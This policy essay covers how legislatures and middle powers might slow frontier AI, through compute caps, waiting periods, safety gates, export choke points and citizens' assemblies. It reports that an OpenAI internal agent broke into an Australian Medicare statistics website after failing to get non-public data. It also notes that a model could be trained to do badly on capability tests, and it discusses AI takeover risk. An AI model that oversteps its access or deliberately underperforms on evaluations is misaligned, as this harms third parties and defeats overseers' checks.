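The most detailed input limit comes from the AI Futures Project. Dean and Larsen, whose method of logging and auditing a company's computing jobs would also help verify a treaty, give an example of how a company's compute might shift:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
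| Software that watches for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The missing 2% and 1% are customer use that feeds back into training, which they count towards capabilities. Companies should find this much easier to accept than switching chips off, because they would keep earning money from customers.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

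A year may seem a small gain from cutting a company's capabilities compute from 66% of its total to 15%. One weakness is that the cap is a percentage, so the compute it allows grows with the company's total. If a company has 100 units of compute, the cap cuts its capabilities compute from 66 units to 15. If its total then doubles every year, the cap will allow 30 units after one year and 60 after two, and will reach 66 soon afterwards. Better algorithms would meanwhile let the company do more with each unit. A cap on the absolute amount would not loosen as total compute grew, though better algorithms would still weaken it, and it would favour whichever company was already ahead.

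Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could get around them fairly easily. The obvious way is to label capabilities research as "safety". Lifland and colleagues describe a subtler way, in which an outside company pays to use the developer's model, generates training data with it and sells the data back, so that the developer appears only to have served a customer. Lifland and colleagues would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would have auditors with extensive access check that they comply.

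To discourage companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring them to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that included capabilities research would then fund it alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced methods for fear of revealing them, so they suggest starting at about 5% and adjusting the rules before raising the share.

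### Waiting periods

Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. This is the only one of these ideas that a leading company has said it will try on itself. Amodei says the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He calls it a speed limit, but it restricts when researchers may use a model and doesn't cap how much better the next one may be.

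Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay such measures would produce:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Legally required wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

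These figures are medians from a forecasting model, and they are very uncertain. By the same forecast, Anthropic's six-week delay to the main training of its next AI model pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate somewhat understates the effect.

The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of updates that are each too small to count. It could also train a model to do badly on the test used to decide whether an improvement is significant. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this by training the model on AI research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

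Their own version, from August, would let companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then usually have a model before the developer's researchers could use it to build the next one, giving outsiders, including legislators, a chance to learn what it could do. Legislators would probably benefit more from that chance than from the delay itself.

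### Who decides what is safe enough

Safety gates are the most appealing of the three in principle, because they slow a company down only when its work is dangerous. In the most ambitious version, proposed by Lifland and colleagues, several independent assessors would estimate the risk of each company's work, and companies could not exceed a set level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

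That figure is astonishingly high. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe passes 40% after about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

Lifland and colleagues give 40% as an example of the risk that might remain if the United States acted alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. They don't think 40% is a good outcome, and they note that American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Still, a regulator who adopted their number would be accepting a 40% risk on behalf of everyone alive, and it is hard to imagine a legislature explicitly voting for that.

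Gates are also easy to game, because the result depends on judgement. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and nobody could prove that a lenient assessor was wrong. A government could also abuse a gate by failing a company it disliked. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so young.

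A compute cap is much cruder than gates. Lifland and colleagues expect it to save time mostly early on, before the dangerous stage. But it applies equally to every frontier company, and journalists and voters can understand what counts as breaking it. For a democracy that doesn't fully trust its regulators, that is a strong reason to begin with a cap, even though gates would work better if the regulators were expert and honest.

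### What a year would buy

A year's delay would be long enough to pass one law and bring it into force at the speed of SB 53. It would cover about half the time needed for the RAISE Act and less than a third of that needed for the AI Act. The two remedies therefore depend on each other, because slower AI gives little help to a legislature that starts drafting only when the slowdown begins. A legislature with a bill ready could use the year well.

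The United States could not easily extend the year alone. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted. They think an international agreement could add years or even decades.

Lifland concludes from this that AI research should be paused as soon as possible and the pause used to seek a deal with China, with research resuming only if negotiations fail. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. National laws and a modest slowdown can satisfy someone who thinks two more years of research would make advanced AI safe, but anyone who expects it to take ten needs the treaty, along with verification that rival governments have yet to try.

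### Evidence that could settle the question

The new Congress will provide a useful test of what slows AI legislation. If a frontier AI bill passes in 2027, researchers should record how long it spends in committee, in negotiation with the White House, in court and waiting for technical standards. If the voting takes weeks and the rest takes years, reformers should address the lack of expertise and the influence of lobbying before they take decisions away from legislatures. If the bill stalls because voters and their representatives truly disagree, democracy itself is causing the delay, and only slowing AI development would help.

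Governments could also rehearse their response. An auditor could send a regulator a mock report that a company had crossed a threshold, and observers could time how long officials took to confirm it, order a limit and explain their decision to a legislative committee. A government that did this in two weeks could keep up with models released every six weeks, but one that took six months could not, even with a well-written law.

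Organisers could test AI-assisted deliberation by randomly assigning people to assemblies with either human facilitators or an AI mediator. All the assemblies would hear from the same experts and consider the same question about AI. Organisers would then compare how long the assemblies took, what members learned and whether lawmakers could use the results.

The pacing proposals need trials inside companies. Anthropic could apply its 14-day wait to some research teams, chosen at random, and METR could compare their progress with that of the other teams. If the teams that waited fell behind by about as much as Lifland's model predicts, legislators would have a tested measure to write into law and a rough idea of how long the wait should be. If they hardly fell behind, a waiting period would be mostly symbolic, and Congress would do better to start with compute.

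## Can countries without frontier developers influence those that have them?

If Congress made AI companies wait before using a new model to build the next one, the rule would affect people everywhere, but only Americans elect Congress. To influence such decisions, other governments have to use what the developers or their home countries want from them, such as chip-making machines, customers and sites for data centres.

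Some people think countries without frontier developers have almost no influence over those that have them. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and a government with no frontier developer in its jurisdiction cannot order one to stop. Others hope that middle powers, states with significant economic or diplomatic influence other than the United States and China, can do more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice between the two.

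The two sides often mean different things by influence. A country may want to choose which AI it uses, change the products that companies sell there, or change what those companies train. Making a chatbot comply with Italian privacy law is much easier than making a company in San Francisco delay a training run.

### Machines, chips, memory and materials

Besides TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, AI chips depend on companies in Japan and South Korea. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that lets ASML's machines print circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A long stoppage in any of the four countries would cut the supply of new AI chips everywhere.

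These governments have restricted exports several times, usually because Washington wanted them to:

| Supplier | Restriction | Who decided | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019; licences for some older ones since 2023 | Dutch government | United States |
| Taiwan | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 | US Commerce Department | United States |
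| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since 2023 | Japanese government | United States |
| South Korea | Limits on selling high-bandwidth memory to China since the end of 2024 | US Commerce Department | United States |
| Japan | Tighter controls on three chip materials sold to South Korea, 2019 | Japanese government | Nobody outside Japan |

Washington could decide for Taiwan and South Korea because its export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology, including nearly every advanced chip. The Dutch and Japanese governments made their own decisions, but under the threat that Washington would apply the same rules to their companies' products. The most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML, for example, use light sources developed in San Diego.

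Japan acted alone in 2019 when it imposed controls on exports of materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies looked for other suppliers and began making some of the materials themselves, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended them two days later. Governments have therefore used these choke points for their own purposes, but against other middle powers. None is publicly known to have used them to demand safer behaviour from an American AI developer.

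A current dispute will show how much independence the Dutch have. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict China's access to immersion DUV machines, an older type than ASML's most advanced machines, and stop companies from servicing those already in China. Allies would get 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

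Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice about the US MATCH Act by late June, NL Times reported in *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

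The elected Dutch parliament is making a serious attempt to influence American policy, but it is defending Dutch freedom to sell to China. If it succeeds, China will find it easier to make chips, which may benefit ASML but hinder efforts to slow AI down.

The Netherlands could let ASML sell new machines only to factories that report where their AI chips go. That would help inspectors verify a treaty, but it would be a clumsy way to pressure OpenAI. Refusing to sell new machines would hurt TSMC first and might not reduce the supply of chips for a year or more, because existing machines would keep running. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster, but the United States could respond by withholding American parts from ASML. Supplier countries would therefore be better able to help enforce an agreement the United States wanted than to impose one on it.

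### The price of selling in Europe

A country or bloc with a large market can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies adopt a European rule worldwide because running two versions of a product would cost more. Whether this happens with AI depends on the rule. A rule about training should spread, because training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. A rule about outputs may not, because a company can comply by adding a filter for European users only.

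The EU's main tool for frontier models is its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and asks developers to define unacceptable risks, test for them and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act.

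The Commission's first list of signatories, published that August, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or recall it. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

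A developer with sales of €30 billion a year, including €6 billion in the EU, could be fined at most €900 million, much less than a year of its European sales. A recall is therefore the stronger threat, but it would also take the model away from the European hospitals and businesses that rely on it.

Developers have already changed or withheld products under pressure from governments with no frontier developer of their own:

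| Date | Pressure | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then added privacy notices, an opt-out from training and age checks |
| 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information about Google's chatbot, Bard | Launched it in the EU in July, about two months after most other countries |
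| 2024 | Meta complained that EU rules were unpredictable | Withheld versions of its Llama models that could interpret images |
| January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, over sexualised images of real people | Restricted Grok's editing of such images |

The Grok case is encouraging because neither Indonesia nor Malaysia is a huge market for AI. But British and Californian authorities were also investigating, so nobody can tell how much the two bans achieved. Meta's response was less encouraging for Europeans, who got fewer products.

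All four cases concerned products that were already available or soon would be, and none stopped a company from training a more capable model. The code's safety chapter could have deeper effects, but these will be hard to measure because several signatories had their own safety policies before it existed.

### Acting together

Middle powers have more influence together because a developer can afford to lose one small market but not many. Suppose a company makes 2% of its profits in Australia, 3% in Canada, 5% in the United Kingdom and 6% in Japan. All four want outside inspectors to examine its unreleased models. The inspections would delay its work and cost it 12% of its profits, so if only one country threatened to shut it out, it would rather leave that country than agree. If all four make the threat together, it would lose 16%, so it does better to let the inspectors in. But if the United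 States persuades Japan to drop out, the company would lose only 10% by refusing, and it can turn the inspectors away.

Proposals for such coalitions multiplied in 2025 and 2026, though most ask little of their members. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes that small groups of countries combine complementary strengths instead of pursuing an AI independence that none of them can achieve. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) proposes that Britain help bring such groups together. Britain is well suited to this because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. An earlier Chatham House article, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), uses past cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

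*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a far more demanding plan. Member countries would ban dangerous AI research at home, let one another verify the ban, and restrict trade with countries that continued the research. The pressure would grow as more countries joined. Amadori and colleagues take the danger seriously, but their plan would require governments to risk a trade war with both superpowers before they have agreed on much easier measures.

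Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has done the most to popularise the idea that middle powers must act together or have others decide for them, which he put to the World Economic Forum in January 2026. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, saw the same thinking behind Carney's visit to Europe in September.

Other governments have taken up the milder parts. That month 21 countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, but the United States and China did not join them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an international AI defence centre to share good practice and try to anticipate advances in AI (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France*, 2026). Both steps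 may help governments prepare, but neither forces a developer to accept a condition or lose a market.

The United States is also organising these countries through Pax Silica, its initiative to protect AI supply chains. In November it signed a declaration under the initiative with a group of partners. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports eight partners rather than nine, and says the declaration is meant to protect technology from risks involving China. An alliance like this makes it easier for suppliers to coordinate against China, but probably harder for them to coordinate against the United States.

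Some middle powers would rather make their own bargain with the United States. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that aligned itself with the US from a position of strength. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American project to build large AI data centres, and in return it expects computing power that few of its neighbours can get. To attract such a country, a coalition would have to offer it something better.

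### What Australia could do about OpenAI

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI used internally was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

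OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company waited until 10 September to tell Australia, and did so by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

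The news took 92 days to get from OpenAI's agent to the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). OpenAI apologised. The government ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026) and commissioned a review of its response.

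The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government's procedures, which suited attacks by malicious hackers but not an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

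On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to manage security throughout a model's development, let outsiders check their models and quickly report incidents, including any in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. The standards would apply to every frontier company that wanted to operate in Australia, and companies that broke them would face financial penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The review also suggested making it an offence for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

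This is an ambitious response for a country of about 28 million people, and it came within two months of the news. But legislation will not follow until 2027. EconoTimes points out in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that under the accepted recommendations, officials are to consider mandatory reporting, but there is no duty to report and no start date.

The Australian government could not have discovered OpenAI's internal records of the breach by itself, and it could not make OpenAI stop using similar agents in the United States. It was also unclear whether the breach had broken Australian law. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, Albanese did not answer directly.

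To "maximise leverage", the review recommends that the government encourage AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. A company with valuable data centres and staff there would find it harder to ignore a regulator, but the government would also find it harder to punish a company that employed many Australians. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), the breach has already brought closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals.

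### Dependence and retaliation

Most governments that might confront American AI companies rely on American companies for cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, and two of the three also develop frontier models. Moving a ministry's records to another cloud provider could take years, even though the ministry can change its chatbot in a week. *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (Chatham House, 2025) describes Washington and the large technology companies pushing other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI.

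Dependence on the United States for security makes open defiance even riskier. Taiwan and South Korea have two of the strongest positions in the supply chain, but Taiwan depends on American weapons and South Korea hosts some 28,500 American troops. Neither is likely to withhold chips or memory in a dispute over AI safety. The Netherlands relies on NATO, though its campaign against the MATCH Act shows that an ally can still argue forcefully about trade.

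Washington has shown that it will retaliate over technology policy. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies.

China retaliates too. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, in September 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and within two months the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so a country can do a lot of damage without the most advanced technology.

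### Models that never leave the company

Control over market access gives countries the least influence over models that never enter the market. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before release, and its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to those that companies put on the European market. If a developer uses its best model only to build the next one, Europeans may not see the results until months later, in another product. Anthropic's three unreleased models show that this gap is already normal.

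Australia's plan tries to close the gap by making internal security a condition of selling anything in the country. This is sensible because companies need customers to pay for their computing power. A developer could withhold its strongest model, but it would still lose sales of its other models if it broke the rules. Violations would be hard to detect, however. OpenAI's agent left traces on an Australian website, but Australia would have no evidence if an agent misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers. Regulators would need embedded evaluators or protected whistleblowers, and the US government could forbid companies to share that much information with foreigners.

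The translator in Lima would benefit from such rules only indirectly. Peru could copy Australia's law, but its market is smaller, so a company might prefer to leave. Peru would do better in a coalition, provided the larger members let it help decide the conditions.

### Evidence that would change the answer

The MATCH Act will test the supply lever first. If Congress drops or softens the bill because of Dutch opposition, a single middle power will have changed American policy on an issue Washington considers vital. If Congress passes it and the Dutch government complies within 150 days, the United States will appear to control the choke point even though it is in the Netherlands. A Dutch refusal would be the most informative result, because Washington would have to decide how far to punish an ally it needs for its own chips.

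To measure the influence that comes from market access, researchers should look for changes in what companies do before release. The AI Office could publish a list, with trade secrets removed, of the tests or safeguards that developers added after it intervened. Researchers could then check whether customers in other countries received the same protection. Europe would have global influence if the changes reached every user, but only local influence if companies just added filters for Europeans or withheld more models from them.

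The number of days a foreign developer takes to report an incident is an unusually clear measure of Australia's influence. OpenAI took 83 days. If several companies reported within a week under the new law, and their reports covered internal agents as well as products, a middle power would have changed how frontier developers behave. If the law produced no reports, its effect would be harder to judge unless inspectors could confirm that there had been nothing to report.

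Coalitions need to test whether their members will make sacrifices. For example, five or ten countries could agree not to buy AI for public services from any developer that refused to report internal incidents. Each could apply the rule through its own procurement law, without banning anything. If the group held together after Washington offered one member a better deal, that would be much stronger evidence that middle powers have influence than any declaration so far.

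## Do citizens' recommendations change what AI developers and governments do?

A hundred citizens chosen by lot cannot pressure an AI developer the way a government can, by threatening to shut it out of its market. Their recommendations matter only if a company or government acts on them.

Even when a sponsor does what citizens recommended, the recommendations may not be the reason. A sponsor that already agreed with them would probably have done the same without asking. The most useful evidence is therefore what sponsors did after citizens disagreed with them.

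### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into technology, asked Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. A survey company recruited them to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

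Participants used Polis to write 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements. They then selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

A statement needed far more than a simple majority to qualify in this process, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal paper, warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. The score multiplies the levels of agreement in two opinion groups, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% support in each.

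About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in tests of mathematics and language, but the one with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. So public input can change how a model behaves. But the researchers could not directly measure how closely the model followed its principles, and they left the model to settle conflicts between those principles. Settling such conflicts is the hard part, because a principle of free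 speech and one against offensive language can both win wide support.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle encouraging respect for disability rights, taken from the public constitution project. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. The change was small, but it is a fairly clear case of influence because the company's earlier principles did not focus specifically on accessibility.

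### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI also began in 2023, by giving ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One project involved vTaiwan, a Taiwanese group that consults the public online. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* reports that participants in a global exercise voted on 389 statements about priorities for AI governance, and that 307 of them won at least 70% agreement. When a group of young people discussed regional and cultural differences in AI, only two of 51 statements reached that level. Agreement on broad priorities evidently does not guarantee agreement on how rules should vary between cultures.

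The grants paid for experiments with methods, and OpenAI had not promised to follow any team's results. But it set up a team to develop the ideas further, which led to a larger study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They ranked four possible answers to each of at least five requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply.

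OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. The ranking model had also been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have reflected those preferences as well as the Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

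OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. The company also said it was less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking rules, which override the others.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. People compared answers to one request at a time and did not have to consider, for example, what would happen if somebody used the same permission to mass-produce targeted political persuasion. A citizens' assembly could have considered such effects, but OpenAI did not convene one.

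### Meta and the six-company forum

Meta uses deliberative polls, which give people time to learn and talk before they answer. In October 2023 it ran one with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports the results from 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. A year later, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, including how proactive and personalised they should be.

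Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a recurring theme among participants, who accepted many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept people properly informed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta said the 2023 forum would complement what it heard from experts and others. It published the results but did not commit to following them.

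In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India took part. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

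These views are sensible, but they required little of the companies. Cohere's chief AI officer said that they underscored the importance of "our key focus areas", which suggests that they mostly matched what the company already believed. Neither Meta nor Stanford named a product or policy that any of the six had changed as a result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which offer the strongest public models, did not sponsor the forum. The organisers planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

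The questions also covered only how people would use agents. Participants did not decide how quickly companies should automate AI research or what risk of catastrophe is acceptable, although those decisions may affect them far more than how an agent interacts with them.

### The rulebooks of 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasoning behind its principles. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. No published evidence shows that it consulted a representative group of the public or repeated the 2023 exercise.

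OpenAI seemed more committed to public input. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it said it was investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". On 29 October it published a new version of the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes this version as reorganised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

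Some wording from the 2025 study may survive in that version. But participants had ranked chatbot answers more than a year earlier. They did not choose the five values or decide which should come first, so the study probably had little influence on the new structure. OpenAI could make the public's influence much easier to trace by marking the passages that came from public input.

### Forty people in Lausanne

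Governments can do more than companies with citizens' recommendations because they can turn them into law. However, the 2025 citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had no government backing. The AI centre at EPFL, one of the two federal universities that built Apertus, organised it with the University of Geneva.

According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey, and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education level, political views and canton.

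Members had unusual freedom to choose which problems to work on. They produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a label for work made by people. They also wanted to tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses and to let authors refuse to have AI use or modify their work.

The proposals also include long-term public funding for AI research, with EPFL and Apertus as examples. An EPFL professor gave the introductory talk, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have supported the funding without that talk. But when a sponsor stands to gain from a recommendation, someone else should present the expert evidence.

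Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly, but no authority had promised to respond to it. The organisers describe the assembly's proposals as a basis for further academic, institutional and political discussion. When they reported in February 2026, they were still exploring how to bring the proposals into those discussions.

### Taiwan's assembly and the law against fraud

Supporters of citizen deliberation cite Taiwan most often. On 23 March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll about AI and "information integrity", or keeping what people read and watch online accurate. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that officials sent 200,000 text messages to randomly selected numbers and got 1,760 valid replies. They selected people by gender, age and region, and 447 attended both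 sessions, in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who worked in digital jobs.

Participants considered whether platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to detect and label false information. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both, which gives legislators little help in dividing the work between platforms and government. Deliberation had a much greater effect on support for making platforms disclose their algorithms, which fell from about 83% to 56%.

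In early April, the cabinet brought several ministries together to draft a law against fraud, according to a Taipei Times (2024) commentary. The cabinet approved the bill in May, and it became law in July. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the law required Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify their advertisers' identities and to remove or block fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice.

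The law came less than four months after the assembly, much faster than the AI laws of Europe and the American states. Tang, then digital minister, presents the assembly as a response to deepfake scam advertisements. The ministry's report links the participants' views to the draft law, which would also make advertisers disclose deepfaked images of people.

The evidence that the assembly caused the law is weaker than this sequence suggests. None of the four discussion topics was specifically about fraud, and more than 85% of participants already supported heavy fines for platforms before they deliberated. The government also had a strong reason to act without the assembly. Telephone and online fraud made up 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

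The law also covers much less than the participants discussed. For example, they supported suspending AI systems that broke standards for information integrity, but earlier attempts to regulate digital services more broadly had failed. *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, by the Taiwanese research group IORG, describes two major proposals, in 2018 and 2022, that the legislature never began to debate. The assembly may have given ministers confidence to act quickly on fraud, but it did not overcome opposition to wider rules.

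### A consultation in English schools

A case in England has a more direct link to a policy. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reports that teachers led the discussions using a toolkit, and that more than 1,000 students, including some with additional educational needs, took part over six weeks. The schools were not chosen by lottery, so the students were not a representative sample.

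The students stressed that schools should preserve student-teacher relationships when introducing AI. According to Davies, their views led the government to change its standards for generative AI in schools. He works for Connected by Data, the organisation that ran the project, so comparing the old and new standards would provide stronger evidence than his account.

If Davies is right, it probably helped that the department had asked a narrow question about rules it controlled. It could act on the answer without a new law or the cooperation of a company in California.

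### From global surveys to the United Nations

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, regular online surveys of people in dozens of countries. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes one round, which accompanied the six-company forum and asked how far people would trust AI agents and which trade-offs they would accept. Respondents don't have to reach agreement, so the surveys show what people around the world think but don't produce joint recommendations. The project can share its findings with AI companies but can't make them respond.

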